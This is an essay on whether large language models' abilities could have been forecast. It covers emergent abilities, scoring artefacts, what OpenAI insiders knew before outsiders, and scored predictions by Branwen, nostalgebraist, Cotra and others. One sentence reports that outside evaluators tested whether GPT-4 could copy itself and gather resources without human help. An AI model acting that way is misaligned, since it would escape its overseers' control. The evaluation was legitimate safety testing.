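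Ganguli and colleagues compared abilities to weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on a particular Tuesday. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. Besides GPT-3's addition, they cited Gopher's scores on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. They also suggested that an ability may surprise people because nobody thought to test for it. Language models accept any text as input, so a whole area of competence can go unnoticed until somebody tries it. As an example, they gave language models descriptions of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. They think nobody should use language models for this, and chose it to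 show that a harmful ability can appear unnoticed as models grow.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They collected examples from several model families, and the sizes at which abilities appeared varied a good deal. GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion and about five times the compute. Chinchilla did well on MMLU at 70 billion parameters, and Gopher only at 280 billion. A forecaster who knew the threshold for one family could still have been far off for the next.

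Some techniques also seemed to work only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Training LaMDA-type models to follow instructions hurt their performance if they had 8 billion parameters or fewer, although other researchers soon made it work in smaller models of another design. Someone who tried either method on a smaller model in 2021 could reasonably have given up on it, and few people outside the large companies had access to larger ones.

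Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, bears most directly on the believers' foresight. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on it. In 2020 Brown and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that GPT-3's design was at fault and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. As Wei and colleagues point out, PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, at 540 billion parameters but not at 62 billion. So on this task OpenAI's own researchers, like the skeptics, underestimated what a larger model could do.

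### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers mark the answers. The argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, begins with loss, which falls smoothly. The probability of getting a single token right therefore rises smoothly as well:

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

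where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. If a task requires *L* tokens in a row to be correct, and errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is about *p*(*N*) to the power *L*. Take a sum whose answer has five digits, and treat each digit as one token.

| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
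|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount at each step, but exact accuracy gains 5 points on the first step and 26 on the last. A plot of exact accuracy alone shows almost no change for a long time and then a surge, even though the model has improved at a steady rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens in an answer needed changing, instead of marking it right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but added many more test questions, the small models scored above chance. A test of 2,000 problems can't detect an accuracy much below 0.05%, so some of the zeros in earlier results were actually very small numbers. Among the BIG-Bench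 tasks that other researchers had labelled emergent, they found that over 92% of the cases appeared under two kinds of scoring, exact match and multiple choice. That share would be more informative alongside the proportion of all BIG-Bench tasks scored in those two ways.

The argument explains much of the flat stretch in GPT-3's arithmetic scores, but the rise that follows is still steep. If each three-digit sum is treated as three independent digits, 8% exact accuracy corresponds to 43% per digit and 80% to 93%. Below 6 billion parameters, the per-digit figure was under 22%. This estimate is crude, since carrying links the digits and GPT-3 does not read numbers digit by digit, but it suggests that the model went from mostly wrong to mostly right in two increases of scale under either way of scoring. Exact accuracy is also the measure that matters to people who want a sum done, because they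 need the whole answer to be right.

The reply weakens the believers' claim to foresight more than it supports it. If per-digit accuracy was rising all along, someone with access to OpenAI's small models in 2019 could have measured it, extrapolated the trend and predicted that a much larger model would be able to add. No one is known to have done so. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the scoring argument. They had found that loss on six emergent tasks was improving while the scores were still at chance, but said this did not tell them at what model size the scores would rise.

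### Whether later work made the jumps predictable

Rylan Schaeffer, the lead author of the reply, returned to the problem a year later and got less encouraging results. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely results on individual questions tracked training compute, using twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five model families, none above 13 billion parameters. On a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the researchers divided that probability by the total for all the listed answers, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and accuracy tracked compute even less closely.

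Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, a small model gives the correct choice a probability of 10% and the best wrong choice 8%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model doubles the probability of the correct choice but gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the wrong choices too, and nobody has an established scaling law for those. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which had worked in 2023, barely helped here. The Brier score can smooth out a jump without making the result easier to predict.

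*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) came closer to supplying the threshold missing from the Go example. The researchers scored models at successive stages of training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Scores began to climb only after pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. This held for two continuous measures as well as for accuracy. With such a threshold and a scaling law for loss, a forecaster could estimate how much compute an ability needs. But the threshold becomes visible only after some model has crossed it, so the method can estimate when later models will gain an ability but can't predict when it will first appear.

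More recent research has moved away from the view that all the jumps are illusions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, accepts that the choice of measure explains some reported cases, but also cites sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shift abruptly at the same time in small models. Both works deal largely with single training runs, and a forecaster can't infer from an abrupt change during a small model's training what a model a hundred times larger will be able to do.

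## What laboratory staff knew before outsiders did

OpenAI's staff saw what each new model could do before anyone else, so some of what looked like foresight between 2019 and 2023 may have been early access. For example, an OpenAI employee who said in December 2022 that the next GPT would pass a bar exam was closer to reporting than forecasting, because the company had finished training GPT-4 four months earlier. The insiders' dates below come from OpenAI or from Dario Amodei, and outsiders can't check them.

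| Evidence | When insiders had it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's general case for scale | 2014 to 2017 | His interviews of 2023 and 2026 |
| GPT-2, full version | By February 2019 | Scores in February 2019, the model itself in November 2019 |
| Scaling laws for loss | 2019 | January 2020 |
| GPT-3 | Before May 2020 (OpenAI gave no date) | Paper in May 2020; access by waiting list from June 2020, open access from November 2021 |
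| GPT-3.5 | Around March 2022 | November 2022, as the model behind ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 |
| OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's loss and coding scores | Before training ended in August 2022 | 14 March 2023, together with the results |
| GPT-4's size, compute and training data | Before August 2022 | OpenAI has not published them |

Up to GPT-3, outsiders usually caught up within months. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, the amount of training text and the scores of all eight versions, so a reader in the summer of 2020 had most of the numbers that OpenAI's staff had. Most readers couldn't try the model, though, because OpenAI let developers in from a waiting list. Outsiders waited seven months for GPT-4's scores, which came without the facts needed to extrapolate from them, such as the model's size.

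### Amodei's memo

Amodei has given the fullest account of an early argument for scale inside OpenAI, though he gave it from memory. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he had formed his view gradually between 2014 and 2017. He began to form it at Baidu, the Chinese search company, where his group was trying to build the best speech recogniser it could. When he added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, he saw "very consistent patterns" in the results. At first he assumed the patterns were specific to speech, but he then saw them at OpenAI in the video game Dota and in robotics. GPT-1, the small predecessor of GPT-2, convinced him that they also held for language, because with a little extra training it could do tasks other than predicting text.

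Amodei credits some of this to luck. A postdoctoral researcher has to come up with an idea that looks clever and new, while he had plenty of data and processors and was told to make one system better. By his account, the job gave him the edge, and others in the same job might well have noticed the same patterns.

Amodei described the memo to Patel in a 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He called it "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and dated it to 2017. According to the memo, clever new methods matter little and about seven things matter a lot. The first four were the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. The fifth was an objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal in a game. The last two concerned keeping the arithmetic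 stable.

The memo is weaker evidence of foresight about language models than its reputation suggests. Amodei says it was not about language models in particular. He also says that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, so either the memo's year is wrong or he was thinking of results that only staff had seen. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepts that he is not rewriting his past views. That may be right, but it is one reader's judgment, and outsiders know the memo mainly from Amodei's descriptions. Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* reached much the same conclusion as the memo in 2019, using the published history of the field.

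Amodei was also less sure at the time than later accounts suggest. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019 it was "a 50/50 thing", though he thought most people's estimate was far lower. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that he and the OpenAI colleagues who later co-founded Anthropic with him were among the first to recognise the scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. They published them in January 2020, so they probably had this evidence to themselves for a year at most.

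Despite his inside access, Amodei said in the 2023 interview that he "was not prescient" about what would follow GPT-3. He had thought that the model already grasped the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning (training by reward) would be more efficient than continuing to enlarge models. He expected scaling to keep working but doubted it was the best path. He knew that the probability a model gives to the correct answer to a sum can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand before the model gets the sum right, which is the kind of hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues described. He still called specific abilities "very hard to predict".

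### Who saw GPT-4 early

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but launched ChatGPT that November on the weaker GPT-3.5. By then a fair number of people outside the company had used GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement, the company had trained GPT-3.5 about a year before GPT-4's release as a "test run" of its rebuilt training system.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, is the most useful case here because he says he was doubtful. SHRM's *The Age of AI has Begun* reprints his March 2023 essay, in which he says he had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In mid-2022 he challenged them to build a model that could pass Advanced Placement (AP) Biology, an exam that American high-school students take for college credit, without special training on its questions. He picked biology because he thought the exam tested critical thinking, and he expected the challenge to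 take two or three years. That September he watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and write excellent answers to six open-ended ones.

Other accounts differ on the timing. A New York Times investigation, excerpted by Digital Scholarship, reports that Gates told OpenAI's leaders over dinner that he doubted large language models could work, and that the demonstration came five months later. Business Insider dates the demonstration to August. In each version, his estimate was several times too long. The demonstration changed his mind about the whole field. GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance* reports that he compared it to the arrival of the graphical user interface, the windows and icons that replaced typed commands.

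Gates told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he had been "privileged to see your work as it evolved" but had still been "very skeptical", according to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024). Despite six years of private meetings, he saw where the trend was going only after an afternoon with the finished model. He published the story only after GPT-4 had succeeded, and a converted doubter is good publicity for a company in which Microsoft had invested billions, though it is hard to see why he would invent a bad forecast of his own.

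Gates's challenge to OpenAI, to train a model that could pass the AP Biology exam, was probably easier than he thought. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-3.5 scored 4 out of 5 on the exam, where a 3 normally counts as a pass, and GPT-4 scored 5. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 before Gates issued the challenge, so it may already have had a model that could pass, unless later fine-tuning made the difference. Gates apparently didn't know this, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI had checked.

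Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research had worked with an unfinished version of GPT-4, and published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) eight days after the release. They argued that the model could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete form of AGI, meaning a system with broad abilities to reason, plan and learn at or above the human level. They were judging a model they had already used and had registered no expectations beforehand, so a reader can't tell how much GPT-4 changed their views.

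From August 2022 OpenAI also recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and law to look for dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI summarised the faults and risks the testers found, but that summary does not show whether the model surprised them. By the end of 2022, dozens of people outside OpenAI, including some in the rationalist network, had private evidence about the next model. A confident public prediction from that network in those months therefore deserves less credit than one from 2020 or 2021.

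### Forecasts made with and without private results

The strongest long-range forecasts from that earlier period needed no special access. Finnveden drew his curves from the scores in the GPT-3 paper, and the average scores for PaLM and GPT-4 were later close to those curves. Kokotajlo wrote his scenario the year before he joined OpenAI. The GPT-4 report credits him with "acceleration forecasting", so his forecasts after joining mix public and private evidence.

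OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's loss and coding scores were more precise than Finnveden's, but they relied on small in-house models that outsiders didn't have. OpenAI has published no advance forecast for the bar exam or any of the other human exams GPT-4 became famous for. On this record, private results helped insiders forecast a few narrow measures more precisely, but a careful reader of public papers could predict overall progress about as well.

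Insiders' public statements were most informative when they came with data. Kaplan's team claimed in 2020 that larger models would keep improving and published the curves, so skeptics could examine the claim. The day after GPT-4's release, Ilya Sutskever called it "the latest manifestation of this magic". Asked how OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to make things up, he replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate" (Fortune, 2023). His colleague Jakub Pachocki said the model's greater size and larger training data seemed to account for part of the improvement. Neither man gave a number. In the conversation Axios reported, Altman told Gates that he expected systems with 100,000 or a million times GPT-4's computing power, but added that OpenAI might be wrong. Axios reported no date for the prediction.

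One of the more useful insider statements of the period lowered expectations. In January 2023, five months after OpenAI finished GPT-4, Altman told the venture-capital newsletter StrictlyVC that people who expected AGI from it would be disappointed. He had seen the model, and he was right, which showed that laboratory chiefs did not always exaggerate.

### Surprises and false rumours

ChatGPT surprised its makers. Willison (2025), a programmer who collected accounts of the launch, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it". OpenAI had decided in the autumn of 2022 to shelve the chatbot and work on tools for particular fields, but it changed course in November after those tools failed to catch on internally. Jan Leike, who co-led its alignment work, said afterwards that the team had been surprised and was trying to catch up.

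Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* gives a reason why some employees misjudged the public's reaction to ChatGPT, even though they knew what the model could do. They used the newest systems every day and thought that a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. They also had in mind that Meta's BlenderBot had flopped and that Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days. Still, the claim about abilities is partly about what people find useful, and daily access seems to have made these employees worse at judging that.

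Supposed inside knowledge could also be wrong. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. The number spread, and by late 2022 a chart showing a small dot for GPT-3 beside an enormous circle for GPT-4 was circulating widely on social media. Altman dismissed it as nonsense in the StrictlyVC interview.

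Outsiders could have rejected the rumor that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters sooner with arithmetic. Training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, needed about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. Under Chinchilla's recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter, a 100-trillion-parameter model would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about four million times GPT-3's compute. A design that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need less, but hardly a million times less. After GPT-4's release, Semafor reported that it had one trillion parameters, citing eight people familiar with the inside story. OpenAI has not confirmed that figure.

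### The complaint about disclosure

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding GPT-4's technical details, and promised to share more of them with some outside parties. Gary Marcus objected in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. He called the report a step backwards for science because OpenAI presented it as research while withholding what other researchers would need. Without knowing GPT-4's size, architecture or training data, he wrote, "we don't know how to predict its failures", so society could not prepare for them.

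Outsiders had more need to know a model's training data than its size. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic knew both for their own models and still found specific abilities hard to predict. But outsiders do need the training data to judge whether a good score reflects skill or memory. OpenAI found that parts of the BIG-Bench benchmark had accidentally been mixed into GPT-4's training text, and it dropped those results. It deliberately trained on part of GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and disclosed this beside the score. For the exams, it scored GPT-4 with and without the questions the model had seen in training and reported the lower score. These were sensible checks, but readers could not verify any of them.

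Marcus could foresee the general kind of failure without any disclosure from OpenAI. He noted that OpenAI's list of GPT-4's limitations read much like his March 2022 essay, which had stressed unreliability and falsehoods. Specific failures were harder to predict. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam but only 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for students up to tenth grade, where a blank paper earns 37.5. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that its staff expected such uneven results.

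## Essays by scaling believers and the doubts among them

Outside the laboratories, people who expected scaling to work mostly argued for it in essays, though Finnveden's curves were an exception. Only a few sentences in each essay could have turned out false, and only those are worth scoring.

### After GPT-2

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex was popular among rationalists, wrote about GPT-2 within days of its announcement in February 2019. In one post he compared its rambling prose to a dream. (Roughly) Daily quotes him as writing that "a brain running at 5% capacity" was about as good as the best AI anyone could produce that year. In a second post, *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, he argued that a program trained only to predict text picks up other skills, because he thought intelligence was largely prediction. Gary Marcus mentioned that title in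 *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, as a sign of the excitement over the model.

Alexander deserves some credit for the direction of his argument, which few people shared in 2019. But he gave no date or size for the "step toward", so only a complete halt in progress could have refuted his claim, whereas his later bet on image generators had a deadline.

Other rationalists disagreed about GPT-2 from the start. In *Implications of GPT-2*, a LessWrong contributor proposed having a successor to GPT-2 write one half of a Turing-test transcript while a human judge wrote the other. If the successor passed, developers could simulate a whole organisation of AI safety researchers and put it to work. A commenter replied that GPT-2 did not look like a step towards passing a strong version of the test.

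In one of the few specific forecasts from those weeks, a LessWrong commenter guessed on 21 March 2019 that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 and train on 400 gigabytes of text. The date was right and the size was close, since OpenAI's filtered web text came to 570 gigabytes. The commenter also wrongly guessed that the training data would include pictures and that the public would not hear of the model until 2021.

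### What Branwen committed himself to in 2020

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3, Gwern Branwen acknowledged that he had expected the model to have about 100 billion parameters. He had read the results of several earlier large models as signs that the curves were starting to bend, and he thought developers might struggle to justify going beyond 100 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the curves had not bent. He wrote that he did not know of anyone who had predicted, quantitatively, that this would happen where it did.

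That answer fits poorly with the last part of the essay, where Branwen mocks AI experts for their failed predictions and calls the past decade "easily predicted" for anyone who had listened to the right people. His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast in 1998 that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. But Moravec was forecasting the price of hardware, and he gave no reason to expect that a next-word predictor would learn arithmetic. Branwen also asks the experts whether they had predicted GPT-3's capabilities in writing, though by his own account he had not done so either.

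He extended OpenAI's compute formula by another factor of 1,000 and forecast a loss of about 1.24. GPT-4 probably used far less compute than that, so nobody has tested the forecast, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's loss on comparable text.

Branwen also weakened his own case with a units error. He took GPT-2's loss as 3.3 and GPT-3's as 1.73, concluded that the loss had halved, and asked what a further 30% cut might bring. But 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, while the formula behind 1.73 uses natural logarithms. In the same units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by roughly 25%, though the comparison is inexact because the two models' test texts differed. The next thousandfold increase in compute would therefore cut the loss by about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had astonished him.

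From the published graphs he judged that many benchmarks, including the pronoun test WinoGrande, "would fall" by 10 trillion parameters. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, against about 94% for humans, and if it has one trillion parameters, as reported, it reached that score with a tenth as many as he predicted. It is unclear whether 87.5% counts as falling, because he set no threshold. He also thought models with trillions of parameters would need budgets of roughly $10 million to $100 million. Sam Altman later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the order of magnitude was about right.

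Branwen's worst forecast in the essay was about how other organisations would respond to GPT-3. He thought it unlikely that many would change their research philosophy because of it, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware and the staff but did not believe in scaling. In late October 2020 he added that no other dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) had passed 17 billion parameters. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion, in November and December of that year and did not announce it for another twelve months. Branwen was reading DeepMind's public papers and could hardly have known. Still, a believer outside the laboratories could misjudge them as badly as a skeptic could.

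### Forecasts that came too soon

Andy Jones, then an independent researcher, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, posted to LessWrong in July 2020, he defined an overhang as a situation in which people can already build something far more powerful than anything that exists, and the only reason they haven't is that nobody has noticed. GPT-3 had cost a few million dollars to train, while the largest technology companies were spending tens of billions a year on research and equipment. Jones expected that within months GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook.

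Jones was right that the money was available, but wrong about the timing and the companies. Google's largest published model by the spring of 2022, PaLM, used about eight times GPT-3's compute. The first model near a hundred times was probably GPT-4, which OpenAI finished 25 months after Jones's post. In the summer of that post, two believers forecast how the industry would respond to GPT-3. One expected a race almost at once and the other expected hardly any, but the race came after ChatGPT.

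Some believers overshot by much more. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) looks back on a 2020 Facebook post in which the blogger put AGI one to three years away. The forecast relied on Branwen's maxim that testing can prove a model has an ability but can't prove it lacks one. People repeatedly announced tasks that GPT-3 could not do, and others then found prompts that made it do them reliably. The maxim is sound, but it gives no reason to think that a model has all the abilities that tests fail to find. The blogger deserves credit for revisiting the forecast in public. Judging the believers by their best-known essays misses forecasts like this one, because wrong Facebook posts are rarely cited.

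### Branwen's forecasts of May 2022

Two years after GPT-3, Branwen wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a list of expectations for 2023 and 2024. It is one of the best sources on this question because it covers so many topics and because he later added notes in square brackets, some dated 2025. He also links to a third-party evaluation from October 2024.

| Forecast | What happened | His later note |
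|---|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong: OpenAI launched ChatGPT six months later and the giants followed | "The most important wrong prediction" |
| PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, will remain the largest dense transformer | Right, as far as published sizes show | None |
| Video generation will be the next field to fall, though it may take a long time | Largely right: OpenAI showed its video model Sora in February 2024 | None |
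| Someone will get around to generating music | Right: the startups Suno and Udio did | Both got sued |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them | No one has shown this | Not yet proven, and researchers dropped the question |
| Models will learn continuously without special methods | Developers do not rely on it | Research supports it, but nobody uses it in practice |
| Neural networks will overtake older methods on tables of data | Disputed | "Largely true", though specialists deny it |
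| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's model for many kinds of task, may or may not generalise well | No test: Google redirected DeepMind to language models | "Unknown" |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Wrong, though most of the growth came after 2024 | None |

A reader could score a couple of these rows higher or lower, because he gave no probabilities and few thresholds. The forecast about Gato could not have turned out wrong. Some of his other forecasts were safe, such as that coding assistants would keep improving, and a sensible person with no theory of scaling would have made them too.

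Branwen's best prediction was that parameter counts would stop growing. Most commentators in 2022 still measured progress by model size, and many believed the rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. Branwen had read the Chinchilla paper, published two months before his forecast, and concluded that developers would use new compute to train on more text instead of building larger networks. He therefore gave up his 2020 expectation of models with trillions of parameters. Models with larger totals have appeared since, but they are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and he had limited his forecast to dense models.

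His most important error was expecting big companies to use large models behind the scenes, to rank search results or answer questions, while startups produced the striking applications. By his account, ChatGPT was a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the big companies into dropping their caution. He says he does not feel bad about missing it, because nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular a slightly better model with a convenient web page would be. OpenAI's staff have said the same. But his forecast depended on every big company staying cautious, so it would fail if even one did not. Half of it was right, since the striking application came from a company much smaller than Google.

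Branwen's forecast of "no major progress" in self-driving cars over two years deserves attention despite his silence on it. He thought that cars could not carry computers able to run the largest models, that the last few decimal places of reliability would remain out of reach, and that the established companies had too much invested in old hardware and data to take risks. In May 2022 the public could hail a driverless car from Waymo, Google's sister company, only around Phoenix. Two years later Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week, and by April 2025 it reported 250,000. Its rival Cruise did run into the reliability problem. It lost its Californian permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later. Branwen's forecast was defensible for the first year or so, but it was already doubtful by the end of the two years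 and looks plainly wrong now.

He was also dismissive of other countries, calling China "overrated probably" and writing only "typo for 'USA'" in his entry for Britain. Chinese laboratories have since released openly available models not far behind the best American ones, though mostly after his two-year forecast period ended. His note on the British entry cites Google's merger of DeepMind with its Californian AI group. This is a fair point, but his best forecast relied on the Chinchilla result, which DeepMind's London staff had produced.

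### Nostalgebraist's dissent

Some of the sharpest doubts about GPT-3 came from an admirer of GPT-2, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked with language models and ran a Tumblr bot on GPT-2. In late May 2020 he called OpenAI's new paper "disappointing". He argued that GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what a much larger transformer could do, which people didn't know at the time. By 2020 they did, and he saw GPT-3 as just a larger version of the same design.

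His detailed complaints were about few-shot learning, which Brown and colleagues presented as the main result. He pointed to their graph of SuperGLUE scores against the number of worked examples in the prompt. One example helped, but after that the line was nearly flat, whereas a system that learns as it goes should keep improving with more examples.

He also objected to the arithmetic tests, which put 50 solved problems in the prompt. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, he argued, it should need only a few examples to see what a plus sign meant. If it was inferring the rules from the examples, it had a general reasoning ability that would be astonishing in a language model, and he doubted that the researchers believed this. The result he found most remarkable was that GPT-3 could read the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", and use the word sensibly,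 but the researchers had tried this only six times.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that a larger model of the same design would have more impressive and more general abilities, and that OpenAI had now confirmed it. Many readers upvoted this. Branwen was ruder and compared nostalgebraist to Reviewer #3, the stereotypical hostile referee of scientific papers. Another commenter posed a better challenge by asking what nostalgebraist would have predicted beforehand for a 175-billion-parameter model. He answered that, extrapolating from earlier results, he would have expected better language modelling and better test scores, with fine-tuned models still well ahead of prompted ones. That was accurate for GPT-3 and much more specific than what most of its admirers had written down.

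Nostalgebraist also forecast that the gap between prompting and fine-tuning would probably never close on several tests, including Word in Context and most of the reading tests, because their trends looked flat by 175 billion parameters. The same commenter pointed to tests where scores had stayed flat and then jumped at the largest size, and suggested that the flat ones might do the same later. Nostalgebraist thought most of those jumps were noise. With only eight models, either reading was defensible in 2020, but the later record mostly favours the commenter. PaLM beat chance on Word in Context with no change of design, and GPT-4, which people use almost entirely through prompts, did very well on a wide range of tests.

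He had also expected that "fine-tuning will always be preferred" for practical use. Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot prepares a dataset to fine-tune it, but he was partly right, because OpenAI fine-tunes its chatbots heavily before release so that plain requests work.

The following year he made the case at greater length in *larger language models may disappoint you*, signed nost (2021). He split the enthusiasts' argument into four steps and accepted the first three. He agreed that loss would keep falling with more compute and data, that it might fall all the way to the limit set by the randomness of text, and that a model at that limit would have a large fraction of all human abilities. He rejected the fourth, that models get smarter fast enough along the way to matter. He argued that, for all anyone knew, most of the abilities people care about would appear only with the last small reductions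 in loss, which no affordable model would reach.

The enthusiasts' evidence for that fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2, but nost thought prompting was a bad way to compare the models' intelligence. A prompted model has to guess which task the writer has in mind and then perform it. Larger models get better at both, so a higher score may partly reflect better guessing. He pointed to BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. After routine fine-tuning, it scored about as well as prompted GPT-3 on most of the tests. He reasoned that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores suggested or the extra size had added hardly any intelligence.

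He concluded by forecasting that larger models would have great impact but would be "banal". They would automate routine work with language, and people would build wonderful things with them, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but they would stay weak at it compared with their other skills, and little would come of it. The forecast of great impact has held up well. The reasoning forecast began to fail within months of publication, when Google's researchers showed what large models could do by writing out their steps. He had written the draft in July 2021, and when he posted it in November he warned that he no longer endorsed all of it. He also corrected the claim that nobody knew how much of a model's ability prompting failed to reveal, because other researchers had already found a better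 way to measure it.

### Yudkowsky and neural networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky feared AI but was not a believer in scaling. In his 2008 post *Failure by Analogy*, he attacked the idea that neural networks would become intelligent because they resemble the brain. He said that the networks of the time resembled it very little, and that copying the surface of something that works is no reason to expect the copy to work. He criticised the argument without naming any task that networks would never manage, so GPT-3 could not prove him wrong.

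The best evidence of what Yudkowsky had expected is a remark he made afterwards. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would scale to. The remark came too late to count as a forecast, but it is easier to believe because it counts against him. After 2020, people in the rationalist community who worried about superhuman AI were often also confident in larger language models, and the two views now tend to be confused. Yudkowsky had worried about superhuman AI for well over a decade without sharing that confidence.

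### Cotra's timeline report

Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, which she circulated in September 2020, was the community's most careful attempt to turn scaling into a date. She asked when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In simplified form, that happens in the first year *t* for which

$$S(t) \times H(t) \times A(t) \ge R$$

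Here *R* is the number of operations the training run would need with 2020 algorithms, *S* is the number of dollars a developer will spend on one run, and *H* is the number of operations a dollar buys. *A* is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the number of operations needed since 2020.

*R* is hard to estimate, and Cotra based her estimates on biology. They ranged from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, around 10²⁴ operations, to the computation performed by all nervous systems in the history of evolution, around 10⁴¹. She gave most of the weight to the synapse-based estimates in between, which the Chinchilla result later raised. Combining everything, she put the median date at about 2050. GPT-4's estimated compute already exceeds the lowest figure, which had little weight in her forecast.

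Alexander returned to the report in 2026, in *What Happened With Cotra's Bio Anchors?* He found that Cotra had been roughly right about spending and hardware prices. Her large error was in *A*. She had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and he compared this with an estimate of about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth gives a factor of 3.7, while 200% gives a factor of 243. A millionfold gain from algorithms alone would take about 53 years at 30% a year and under 13 at 200%.

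The 200% figure is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. But even a fourteen-month halving time means progress of about 80% a year. Some evidence for a faster rate was also public when Cotra wrote. In May 2020, OpenAI researchers had reported that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every sixteen months, or about 68% a year.

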